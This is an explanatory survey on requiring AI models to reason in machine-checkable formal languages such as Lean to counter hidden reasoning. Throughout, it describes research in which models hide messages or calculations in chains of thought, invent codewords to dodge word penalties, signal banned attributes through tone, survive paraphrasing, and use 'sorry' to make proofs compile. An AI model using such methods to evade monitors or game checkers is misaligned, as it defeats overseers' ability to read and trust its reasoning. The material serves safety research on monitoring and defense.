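# Requiring AI models to reason in checkable formal languages as a defense against hidden reasoning

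## Hidden reasoning, proof checkers and the proposal to combine them

Formal reasoning requirements are a proposed safeguard for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A model would have to write its steps in a language whose rules a computer can enforce, rather than explain them only in English. The language could be Lean, which mathematicians use to check proofs, or a small programming language with strict types. The proposal is meant to address a weakness in the existing safeguard of reading what a model writes while it works.

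Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model depends on this text and, according to *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), loses a substantial part of its measured ability without it. A monitor, which is a person or program that checks the chain of thought for misconduct, may therefore catch a bad plan before the model acts on it.

That hope depends on two links that *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes, one from the model's internal computation to the written trace and one from the trace to the monitor. The trace may not match the computation, and the monitor may not understand the trace. Either failure allows hidden reasoning, which affects the output but which a monitor cannot recover from the written trace.

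### Three dangers

Steganography is hiding information in material that looks innocent. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes several forms it can take in a chain of thought. In steganographic messaging, a model hides a fact it already has in unrelated text. In steganographic reasoning, it carries out a computation inside text that looks like innocent reasoning about something else. This is the hardest of these skills for models to learn. Encoded reasoning is the broader term for reasoning in text that a monitor cannot read, whether or not the text looks innocent. It would include gibberish that helps the model reach the right answer.

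Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. A model that could solve a problem submits a failed attempt, and a tester concludes that it lacks the skill. Deceptive argument is the most familiar of the dangers, since people do it too. A series of plausible steps leads the reader to a conclusion that the premises do not support, because one of the steps drops a condition or changes the meaning of a word.

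To catch these, a monitor would have to detect three different things: a concealed message, missing effort and a bad step. Logic checkers are designed to find bad steps. It is much less clear how well they detect concealed messages or missing effort, and this depends on what the checker checks.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In most programming languages, every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "piece of text", and a type checker rejects a program that adds a number to a piece of text. Lean uses the same machinery for logic by treating a proposition as a type whose values are its proofs. Proving a proposition P means writing an expression t of type P, written `t : P` in Lean.

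This match between logic and programming is the Curry–Howard correspondence, after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, which proposes to apply the idea to language models, lists the main pairs:

| In logic | In programming |
|---|---|
| P implies Q | a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q |
| P and Q | a pair: a proof of P together with a proof of Q |
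| P or Q | a proof of one of the two, with a tag for which |
| for every x, P(x) | a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) |
| for some x, P(x) | a pair: a particular x and a proof of P(x) |

In Lean, a proof of the proposition "if p holds, then if q holds, p holds" is a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the proof of p. To check the proof, Lean only has to confirm that the function returns a value of the declared type.

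Lean does this with its kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a program with the minimum machinery for building expressions of Lean's logic and checking them. The reference version has about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Cameron Freer. Everything outside the kernel counts as untrusted search, including the automated commands that build proofs and any language model that writes them. The lecture compares a finished proof to a cryptographic certificate, because a small independent program can check it even though producing it may take an enormous and unreliable effort. The kernel's verdict does not depend on who found the proof or how, which is very convenient for users of the theorem but also means that the verdict carries no information about either.

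An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Lean comes with three standard ones. They make logically equivalent propositions equal, allow a proof to pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty, and let mathematicians merge equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, into one. Users may declare more axioms, but Lean cannot check that they are consistent. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* demonstrates the danger by declaring a contradiction as an axiom and deriving 2 = 5 from it in one line.

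The word `sorry` is a legitimate way to do something similar. Lean users write it in place of a missing proof so that they can work on the rest of a file, and Lean fills the gap with a special axiom that can prove anything. The editor warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but it still shows two blue ticks, its marks of success, beside a theorem that relies on another unfinished result. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the theorem does not depend on a `sorry`.

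The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. But a language model may not be trying to deceive anyone, Subramanian writes, though it will find workarounds, such as `sorry`, that make its code compile. For such cases the manual recommends a tool called `comparator`. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the untrusted party submits a solution. The tool then checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every configured kernel accepts it. The strict mode uses several independently written kernels, so a bug would have to affect all of them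 to let a false proof through.

The kernel checks only that a theorem's proof establishes its statement, so people still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it does. Subramanian gives an example from Lean's mathematics library, where a theorem states the familiar formula for the slope of a power of x without any conditions. In ordinary mathematics the formula needs conditions because, for instance, the square root of x has no slope at x = 0, where its graph is vertical. The library avoids the conditions by setting the slope to 0 wherever none exists. The theorem is correct under this convention, but a reader who does not know the convention will take it to mean something false.

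### One theorem, two proofs

The theorem below is very simple: if a and b both hold, then b and a both hold. The statement comes before each `:=`, and the proof comes after it.

```lean
theorem swap_direct (a b : Prop) (h : a ∧ b) : b ∧ a :=
  And.intro h.right h.left

theorem swap_stepwise (a b : Prop) (h : a ∧ b) : b ∧ a :=
  have left_half : a := h.left
  have right_half : b := h.right
  And.intro right_half left_half
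```

Both proofs start from `h`, a proof of "a and b", which is a pair. The direct version takes the pair apart and reassembles it in the opposite order, all in one expression. The stepwise version first gives each half a name. The difference goes deeper than layout. As Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains, Lean translates each `have` line into a function applied to an argument, so the kernel receives two different expressions. (Proofs can also look different and come out the same. The MIT notes write this very theorem in three styles that all produce a single expression.)

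For both `swap_direct` and `swap_stepwise`, the kernel certifies that the expression has type "b and a", for any propositions a and b and any proof `h` of "a and b", with no axioms. Lean even treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. Once a proof is complete, according to *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, "it doesn't matter what the proof is." *Notes on Lean* confirms the rule with a single line of code that Lean accepts.

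That is right for a mathematician who wants to use the theorem. A monitor, however, needs to find out whether this was the statement somebody needed proved, why the writer chose one proof over the other and the name `left_half` over any other name, and what the writer worked out before writing anything. The kernel's verdict would be the same whatever the answers were.

### Three claims in one proposal

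The case for making models reason formally combines three claims. They are separate, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Every step in a formal trace, the part of a model's reasoning written in a machine-checkable language, must have a justification. In English a writer can cover a gap with "clearly" or "it follows that", but in a formal trace a gap is an error. *Safe* (2025), a verification framework, applies this requirement to mathematical solutions in ordinary language by restating the claim made at each step in Lean 4 and then trying to prove it. In *FaithformBench* (2026), such a restatement lists the step's assumptions as premises φ₁, …, φₙ and its conclusion as ψ, and asserts that ψ follows from the premises taken together.

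The weak point is formalization, the translation of a claim and its premises from ordinary language into a formal one. A faithful formalization preserves their meaning. *FaithformBench* extends this idea to invalid steps, which matters because a translation that repairs a bad inference would hide the error the check was meant to expose. Suppose a lease lets a tenant leave early after giving two months' notice, and a model formalizes the premise as "the tenant may leave early". A proof checker would then accept a proof that the tenant may leave tomorrow, even if the tenant has given no notice. Formalization gaming is an unfaithful formalization that lets a proof pass where a faithful one would not.

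Another claim is that a formal language leaves less room for hidden messages. The argument goes back to an early forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, which pointed out that ordinary language can express the same content in many ways. "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack" mean nearly the same thing, so the choice between them can carry other information, as can choices of punctuation, word order and spelling. According to the post, training that rewards only the final result may push useful information into these free choices without anyone intending it. In the discussion under the post, the author agreed that constraining the outputs would reduce this freedom.

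Lean limits the ways a writer can hide information because it has no tone of voice and few synonyms. But the writer can still choose variable names, comments and the order of independent steps, and there are usually many routes to the same theorem. The natural measure of this freedom is covert capacity, the number of bits a writer can convey by choosing among traces the checker accepts. With N acceptable traces, the capacity is log₂ N, so choosing between the two swap proofs conveys one bit, and making ten independent either-or choices in a longer proof conveys ten. Formal proofs also tend to be longer than their informal versions. A formal trace may therefore have less room for hidden information per line but more overall, so the claim that formal languages reduce that room needs to be tested by measurement before anyone relies on it.

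The remaining claim is that a machine can rewrite formal text with a guarantee that its meaning is unchanged. A commenter on the same forum post had proposed rewriting a model's words in another format while keeping the meaning as close as possible. The usual defense in ordinary language now works this way. A second model, the paraphraser, rewords the chain of thought, which scrambles any code that depends on wording. But nobody can be sure that the paraphrase kept the meaning, and some codes do not depend on wording. Another participant in that discussion had expected models to encode information in the ideas they express sooner than in odd grammar. *Conceptual Steganography* later demonstrated such a scheme, which encodes information in the kind of reasoning step the model chooses to take. It survived paraphrasing better than a comparable scheme that used keywords.

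Formal text eases the first of these problems. A program can rename every variable in a Lean proof, reorder the independent steps, and have the kernel confirm that the result still proves the same theorem. It could also try to reduce all equivalent proofs to a single canonical form. This is easy for the swap theorem, because substituting the named halves back into the last line of the stepwise proof gives the direct one. But simplification does not always make two proofs of the same theorem identical. The proposition "if a, then if a, then a" has one proof that returns the first assumption and another that returns the second, and simplification cannot turn one into the other. A stricter program could replace the model's proof with a stock one, which proof irrelevance permits. This would remove any message in the choice of proof, along with everything a monitor might have learned from reading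 it.

The demand for justified steps works against deceptive argument, and the other two claims work against steganography. None of the three does much about sandbagging, because the checker can't check a proof that the model withholds.

### The case for formal oversight

The best-developed arguments for proof checkers as a safeguard concern what models produce. Max von Hippel, co-founder of the startup Benchify, collected them in early 2026 in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. The term "scalable formal oversight", which Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined, covers any use of formal methods to keep an AI system's work within limits set by people. The arguments start from the premise that AI can generate material much more easily than people can audit it. If models become extremely useful while nobody can be sure of their aims, users will need a way to audit the models' work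 without trusting the models.

In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a short letter for a general audience, von Hippel describes the procedure using a calculator app as an example. The user asks the AI to build the app and then to prove that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviors, and a proof assistant checks the proof. He prefers this to changing the model itself because few skills are bad in every context. Breaking into a bank's computers is a crime if a thief does it but useful if the bank's own engineer does, and the model cannot tell which of them is asking. A proof requirement avoids this problem because it applies to the product, regardless of the model. He also argues that the old objection that formal proofs take too much labor is weaker now that language models can write them.

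In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark makes the same point using the analogy of a needle in a haystack. Finding the needle is hard, but confirming that it is a needle is easy, so it does not matter if the code and its proof are too long for anyone to read.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda of Stanford (2026) proposes that people read the formal statement of a theorem instead of its proof, and leave the proof to a proof checker. He starts from a worry in his own laboratory that models produce text faster than researchers can absorb it. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is long and beyond most mathematicians to audit, but the statement of the theorem is short. If both are written in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person only has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. When OpenAI reported in May 2026 that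 a model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, Miranda added a note that such results make it more urgent to divide the checking this way, because expert review will not keep pace with arguments beyond human level.

How well this works depends on how short the statement is, and Fermat's is unusually short. Miranda also cites Cedar, a language in which Amazon's cloud customers write rules about who may access what. By Subramanian's figures, Cedar's theorems are about a Lean model of 1,700 lines, and their proofs take another 5,700. Reading only the model still saves a human most of the work, but 1,700 lines take time to read. The software that customers run is a separate program of 15,700 lines, which Amazon compares with the Lean model by running 100 million tests a night. Miranda is far more optimistic about how widely the method can be applied. He believes that most of what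 people care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically, but he offers little support for this beyond the flexibility of probability theory.

He acknowledges more immediate difficulties. Translating a theorem into Lean takes skill, and he would rather have no proof than a valid proof of the wrong statement. Some true statements have no proof. Shallow reading remains a danger, because whoever approves the statement has to understand it and its definitions and assumptions.

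Von Hippel also concedes that code can satisfy every property its users specified and still be dangerous in a way they did not think of. A very capable system might attack the verifier, or get what it wants by persuading the people who use its output. Many tasks have nothing to do with code, and a proof requirement will not stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Requiring proofs also costs more than having no safeguard, which gives companies a reason to skip it. He considers the most serious gap to be specification, the work of writing down what the AI's product should do. Even experts find this exceedingly difficult, and he doubts that the approach is workable until somebody builds better tools for it. A reader of the post replied that tools would only move the problem. The reader argued that whether something is true depends on whether it follows from the specification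 and whether the specification captures the world, and that a checker working within the specification cannot settle the second question. Von Hippel agreed with the whole comment. When another reader pressed him, he also granted that the research might make misaligned agents better at programming, and said he was unsure how to weigh that.

The UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its Safeguarded AI program in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the program's thesis, Ammann reports that international agreement on this has become less likely and that the program now puts more of its money into verification tools. The program divides the work as Miranda describes, with AI doing the searching and the checker staying small. Ammann writes that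 as the method scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so those are what people must audit.

The advocates hardly discuss hidden reasoning. Von Hippel mentions steganography once, in a footnote about the memory that chatbots keep between conversations, which he thinks a model could use to pass concealed notes to itself. The advocates want to know whether a piece of work is correct. They have made a strong case that a proof checker can determine this once the specification is right, but a model that is hiding something can still produce correct work.

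### Formal reasoning or a formal certificate

"Formal verification" is used here for two different requirements. The weaker one lets the model reason in any form, as long as it delivers a formal certificate with its answer (a statement and a proof that the kernel accepts). Miranda and von Hippel have this requirement in mind. The stronger one requires the reasoning itself to be formal, so that the monitor reads a checked trace instead of an English one. Systems such as *Safe* fall in between, because the model reasons in English and the formal version comes afterwards.

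Perrier applies the stronger requirement to school arithmetic. The model has to write each step as an operation with a declared type, such as an addition that takes two numbers and returns a number. A program checks the steps, connects the valid ones into a graph, and certifies the solution only if enough steps pass and an unbroken path leads from the numbers in the question to the answer. Perrier calls a well-typed trace a strong certificate that the reasoning is faithful to the computation, but weakens this claim considerably by conceding that the traces in the experiments do not necessarily drive the model's answers. Perrier also concedes that much of what models do seems impossible to express in typed steps, because it involves implicit steps and leaps of common sense.

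Experiments with small models show that a model can make a correct, checkable claim even when the reasoning written beside it is unrelated. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained models to write an explanation followed by a short claim that an outside program could verify. They then tested whether the model's internal state, while it wrote the explanation, held the information needed for the claim. In one artificial task, a model with ordinary training got every claim right, but a classifier reading that internal state could recover the correct claim less than 5 percent of the time, which suggests that the explanation contributed little to the claim. Extra training made the internal state hold more of this information, and in a task about computer code the classifier's accuracy rose to 98.6 percent. The written explanations were fluent and appeared next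 to correct claims, but they were still useless because they described unrelated algorithms.

The models were tiny networks and GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the set-up gave them no incentive to deceive. The result is still evidence against relying on the certificate to reveal a model's reasoning, because the verifier approves the claim without examining the explanation. The stronger requirement fixes this by having the checker verify the explanation too, but it cannot force the model to use what it writes. A model that can reach the answer internally can do so first and then write any valid derivation, just as a person who knows that 17 × 6 is 102 can write out the long multiplication afterwards. The formal trace is most informative when the model cannot solve the problem without writing the steps down and has nowhere else to write them.

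## Experiments on reasoning hidden in ordinary text

A model that must write down its steps might still write them in a form that a monitor does not recognize. How much a formal language could help depends on how well models can already do this in English. According to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, nobody has yet observed a production model reasoning steganographically. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked for hidden reasoning, trained it into a model, or set up training that rewarded it.

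### An early demonstration and a defense

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views. Each user's biography included a birth year and whether the user liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To infer the user's politics, the model had to work out the election year and recall who won. Models trained to answer directly matched the user's view 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

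The researchers then paired each of the 18 possible elections with a different bland opening sentence and trained the model on 2,000 examples to begin its answer with the matching sentence. Agreement with the user rose to 80 percent. Models trained to open with one of the 18 sentences at random did no better than those that answered directly, so the benefit came from the choice of sentence, not the extra words. The opening looked like filler, but the model was using it to store an intermediate result. This was a small feat, since that single result amounted to about four bits, and two of the six training runs failed to learn the code even though the researchers had supplied it.

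Roger and Greenblatt also tested paraphrasing as a defense. They built the strongest schemes they could out of programs and prompts, rather than relying on a model's own skill at hiding things, which was poor in 2023. Each scheme hid a random string of bits in an answer. A weaker model reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. The paraphraser had to be weak because a model able to read the hidden bits might carry them over into the new wording.

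The researchers estimated how much hidden information survived paraphrasing from how often the whole message came through. Under their formula, a 30-bit message that survives one time in twenty counts as about 1.2 bits. Some schemes initially hid many bits per answer, but after paraphrasing almost all of them carried fewer than two, or about three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a model could hardly hide a plan. Paraphrasing barely reduced quality on math problems, but it lowered the models' scores on general requests by 8 percent, an early sign that some kinds of text are hard to paraphrase without losing quality.

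### Penalized words and their replacements

The 2023 model learned its code from examples. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can find a code by itself if reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalizes certain words in the chain of thought. A developer might add such a penalty to keep alarming or embarrassing text away from customers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results without showing it how to get them.

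Researchers first penalized a small model for using the multiplication sign in arithmetic problems, and it switched to a word for the sign. They penalized that word and several others, and the model switched to another notation. Once the list of penalized terms had grown to about 70 entries, the model settled on an unlisted character that looked much like the original sign.

In another task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips and was penalized for using the words "heads" and "tails". It replaced them with single letters that had no obvious connection to either side. To test whether the model needed the letters, the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed letter, regardless of which one was correct. Accuracy fell from 98 percent to about 55, close to chance, but didn't fall when they used the same opening without a letter. The model was evidently using the letters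 to keep track of the coin. When the researchers penalized the names of characters in stories, the model invented substitutes, and it did the same for names that had never appeared in its training. Penalizing specific words can therefore teach a model to replace similar words that were never penalized.

Skaf and colleagues call this behavior steganographic, but "encoded reasoning" fits it better because the text was not made to look like it was about something else. Their monitor was a program that searched for forbidden strings, whereas a person reading the coin traces would probably have worked out the letters quickly. The result was also hard to produce, since a code emerged within six hours in only one of three coin-flip training runs. Still, the experiments suggest that banning words does little good when a writer can introduce new names, which formal languages also allow.

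### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

Measurements from 2026 make the danger look smaller, at least for the models tested. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* reports tests in which each model had its chain of thought turned off and received an ordinary request along with a hidden task. For steganographic messaging, the model had to hide a series of values from the prompt in its answer. For steganographic reasoning, it had to compute each value from the one before, for example by keeping a running total, and hide the results as it went. For encoded reasoning, it could write its working openly in gibberish, with no cover text. Another model scored how suspicious the answers looked.

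The researchers tried to elicit each behavior through prompting with examples, reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct examples. The last row of the table shows the only cover task that did not fit the pattern.

| | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | helped one of eight models, GPT-5.5 | learned almost immediately | learned within 200 steps |
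| Steganographic messaging | accurate and inconspicuous in several models | learned in about 100 steps | learned in 300 to 2,100 steps |
| Steganographic reasoning | helped no model | 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% | learned in 900 to 10,200 steps in six of eleven cases, and not at all in the rest |
| Steganographic reasoning, packing task | worked in one of nine models, GPT-5.5 | learned in about 20 steps | learned far faster than with other covers |

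Under both prompting and reinforcement learning, the models hid the first few values correctly and then did no better than guessing. Apparently they computed a few steps internally and wrote down the results, which is only messaging. To reason steganographically, a model has to read back the value it hid, work out the next one, hide that, and continue the cover text, all while producing a single word or symbol. The researchers suspect that doing all this at once makes the skill hard, though they did not test the idea.

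In the packing task, the model tries different ways to fit weighted items into a bag. It can try the combinations in any order, so its choices can encode hidden information. GPT-5.5 used these choices to keep track of a hidden sequence for all 24 steps. It answered the hidden question correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it could write no reasoning. A large Qwen model from Alibaba also learned to use the hidden channel after researchers described the code to it, even though they rewarded it only for a correct final answer.

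They also corrupted one value in the text to check whether successful models relied on what they had hidden. Past the first few positions, no model recovered the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, as expected if they were reading the hidden values back.

The researchers warn that real transcripts of AI agents are full of similar arbitrary choices, such as variable names. The warning also applies to formal languages.

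*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) set a stricter test for steganographic reasoning. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI received arithmetic problems, equations and mazes, adjusted in difficulty so that each model could usually solve them with visible reasoning but not without it. Each model had to solve a problem while answering an unrelated question, and hide its working in that answer. For comparison, it also tried the same problem after writing 400 periods. These filler tokens served as a baseline because producing even meaningless text can give a model room for computation that it never writes down.

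A covert solution counted only if the answer was right, a monitor noticed nothing, and the model had failed the same problem both when answering directly and after writing periods. The success rate was at most 11 percent for any pairing of model and task, and zero for most. The models did worse when hiding their reasoning than when writing periods. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems after writing periods that it did not solve covertly, and it covertly solved none that it had failed after writing periods.

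*NEST* covers 34 models, but most of them did only a counting task, in which the model hides a sequence of numbers from the prompt in its answer. This task tests only the ability to pass hidden messages. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. On sequences with four digits in total, it hid 92 percent of the numbers correctly but got the whole sequence right only 54 percent of the time. At 16 digits, it never got the whole sequence right. It did much better with single-digit numbers, hiding eight in a row without error, and the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught only about 1 percent of its single-digit messages. Average accuracy also rose across versions, from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 percent for Opus 4.5.

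Models can therefore hide short messages that a good monitor misses, but most cannot yet hide a calculation of any length. In some ways the experiments made hiding easier than it would be in practice, since the models were told to hide things and the hidden tasks were far simpler than planning a crime. In other ways they may have made it harder. Karpov used only prompts and, for the reasoning problems, only one type of code. In the other study, the researchers trained mostly small and midsized models and report that only the more capable model in each setting learned steganographic reasoning. Stronger models have come out since.

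The experiments may also have undercounted hidden messages. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three models hide words in 7,200 answers and then try to decode their own messages. In 168 cases, about 2 percent, the model failed to recover a message that a simple program could extract from the text. The experiments in which a model invented its own code could have missed messages in the same way, because they also used the same model as the decoder. On one set of 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, that model recovered 157 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A monitor from one company could therefore miss nearly all the messages that another company's model reads easily.

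### The steganographic gap

In most of these experiments the researchers knew the code, which a monitor normally would not. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does not require knowing the code. It compares how much a text helps a reader who may know the code with how much it helps a reader who does not.

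Let Z be a reasoning trace. The receiver is the model that may know the code, usually the one that wrote Z. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. Both attempt a task that the auditor chooses, once with Z and once without. If U is their score, such as the share of correct answers, then the information each can use is the improvement that Z brings, and the steganographic gap Δ is the difference between the two improvements:

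```
I_receiver = U_receiver(with Z) − U_receiver(without Z)
I_sentinel = U_sentinel(with Z) − U_sentinel(without Z)

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel
normalized Δ = Δ / I_receiver
```

The normalized version is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel cannot get. Strictly, U is the best score any model of the given kind could reach, but in practice the researchers prompt one model and use its average score.

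They tried this on the coin-flip task with models that had learned codewords for heads and tails. In one comparison, the receiver used two codewords for each side of the coin, and the sentinel knew only one for each. Reading the trace raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37, a gap of 15 points. Dividing that gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of about 0.29. With a sentinel that knew no codewords, the normalized gap rose to 0.92.

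The measure depends heavily on the auditor's choice of task. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues applied a cipher that scrambled words but left numbers alone. The gap was close to zero when the task was to predict the answer to a math problem, because the numbers were enough. It was large when the task was to detect whether the trace contained a remark about being tested. The measure also misses information that the receiver acts on only after the audit. A receiver could also shrink the gap by sandbagging, though Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult because the receiver would have to guess how well the sentinel did and match it.

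False alarms are also possible, because a sentinel less capable than the receiver will get less out of a difficult text even when the text contains no code. Comparing several sentinels helps, but a gap between sentinel and receiver does not by itself show intent.

A gap of zero does not mean that a text is candid. The researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide on each one from its summary alone. In the training data, the correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, but the training penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to convey the decision through the tone of its summaries and chose correctly about 90 percent of the time, while the legitimate financial rule would have been correct only 70 percent of the time. The sentinel could use the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. Under this definition the summaries were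 not steganographic, even though a monitor checking them for mentions of nationality would have approved them.

### Why paraphrasing offers no guarantee

Later tests of paraphrasing were less encouraging than the 2023 results, which had made it look like a strong defense. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to signal nationality in loan summaries in six ways. Two used formatting, two used wording or grammar, and two used meaning, for instance by interpreting the same facts about a person's career favorably or unfavorably. A paraphraser then reworded 1,000 summaries for each method, once with gentle instructions and once with instructions to disrupt every possible code. Before the rewording, the trained model recovered the signal every time. The table shows how often it did so afterward, with one figure for each method. Guessing would give 50 percent.

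| Where the signal was | After gentle rewording | After aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording or grammar | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Signals carried by a text's meaning survive paraphrasing because removing them would change what the text says.

The aggressive paraphraser weakened the other signals but also introduced errors. A model acting as judge found damaged content in 16 percent of its paraphrases, compared with 3 percent of the gentle paraphraser's. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half". Even on ordinary summaries with no hidden signal, aggressive rewording reduced accuracy from 67 percent to 59 percent on applications that deserved rejection, because the details it blurred were often the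 unfavorable ones.

This makes paraphrasing unreliable as a test as well as a defense. Anthropic has used paraphrasing to look for encoded reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers paraphrase a trained model's reasoning, then train one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original text and another on the paraphrase. If both copies perform equally well, the exact wording seems not to have mattered. But Anwar and colleagues point out that the copies would also perform equally well if a code had survived the paraphrase.

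*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes another risk of paraphrasing during training, which is that the model may learn codes that survive the paraphraser. One remedy is to train without a paraphraser and add one only at deployment. Another is to train with one paraphraser and then switch to a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first will not survive the second.

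A paraphraser can also do better if it translates codes instead of scrambling them. Anwar and colleagues trained one with a reward for closing the steganographic gap and a penalty for changing the receiver's answers. On the coin-flip task, it nearly eliminated the gap without reducing the receiver's accuracy. But the code was a toy one, with two words for each side of the coin, and the training task had known answers. For ordinary prose, researchers usually check whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning by asking another model, which may be wrong.

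The kernel can check a rewritten proof, but hidden reasoning may still be hard to remove from formal text. Roger and Greenblatt expected code to be harder to paraphrase than prose, since a weak model may not know whether two function calls can be swapped without breaking the program. They suggested coding standards that leave fewer optional choices, but did not test how well these would work.

A search of preprints in late 2026 found no experiment in which a model carried out a hidden calculation inside a formal proof or a program. The search did not cover work on watermarking code, which hides identifying marks in programs. The closest evidence is the packing task, where having many arbitrary choices made hidden calculation easy to learn. The names and the order of steps in a proof are also arbitrary choices, so moving from English to Lean could make hiding calculations easier unless they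 are standardized first.

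## Arithmetic written as typed programs

Researchers first tested checkable reasoning partly on school word problems, because a short program can express the whole solution. They wanted models to be more accurate or easier to interpret, and none of their experiments gave a model a reason to hide anything.

### Letting an interpreter compute the answer

In an ordinary chain of thought, the answer doesn't have to follow from the reasoning before it. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that calculates that a man has $200 and then answers 0, a number that appears nowhere in its working.

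Their method divides the job in two. A language model translates the question into a program with English comments, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. One question says that Rob shingles a house in 2 hours and that Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time. With the comments left out, the model's program amounts to this:

```python
rob = 2 * 60
royce = rob * 2 + 40
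answer = royce
```

Python returns the correct answer, 280 minutes. When the model reasoned in English instead, it wrote that 2 × 2 + 40 equals 120.

The program is a faithful account of how the answer was computed, because running it produced the answer. Editing a line changes the result accordingly. But this guarantee doesn't cover the earlier stage, in which the model translates the question into a program. Lyu and colleagues call that stage "still opaque", since nobody can see how the model got from the question to those particular lines. *Logic-LM* (2023), which similarly passes logic puzzles to a solver, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly.

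Models often formulate the problem incorrectly. Lyu and colleagues sorted 100 of the method's errors on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In 49 the model had broken the question into the wrong parts, in 24 the code was wrong, and in 12 the model had misread the question. One of the misread questions says that Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 if he eats donuts, and asks how far apart the two outcomes will be after five weeks. The program ran without error, but it subtracted one rate from the other and got a difference of 2.5 pounds over the five weeks instead of 15.

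The method still improved accuracy. OpenAI's Codex got 72.3 percent of GSM8K right this way, compared with 63.3 percent when it reasoned in English. When the model had to work out the program's result itself, its score fell to 21.5 percent, close to the 19.6 percent it got with no written reasoning. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in six later models on 40 kinds of algorithmic task. The models got 17.2 percent right when they reasoned in prose, 17.4 percent when they wrote a program and simulated it themselves, and 48.8 percent when Python ran the same programs. Writing in code measurably improved accuracy only when a machine ran the code. The guarantee of faithfulness also depends on this, because when a model simulates its own program, nothing ensures that its answer comes from the program.

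The interpreter ignores the comments, and the method does not force them to match the code, so they are an obvious place to hide a message. A developer could ban them on GSM8K, where Codex scored slightly higher, at 72.8 percent, when the researchers removed all comments from the examples in its prompt. On puzzles about family relationships, however, the model needed the English comments to write the program, and the same change cut accuracy from 58.9 percent to 9.3 percent.

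### Types, rules and gates

Perrier's Typed Chain-of-Thought (2025) adds a check on the program itself, modeled on the Curry–Howard correspondence. GPT-5 reads a GSM8K question and writes a structured list of premises, operations and an answer. Every number has a numeric type (natural number, integer or fraction) and a unit such as `count` or `usd`. Rule schemas state what each kind of step takes in and returns, with ℚ standing for the rational numbers, which include whole numbers and fractions:

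```
Extract-Number : String → ℚ
Compute-Add    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Compute-Mul    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Therefore      : ℚ → Answer
```

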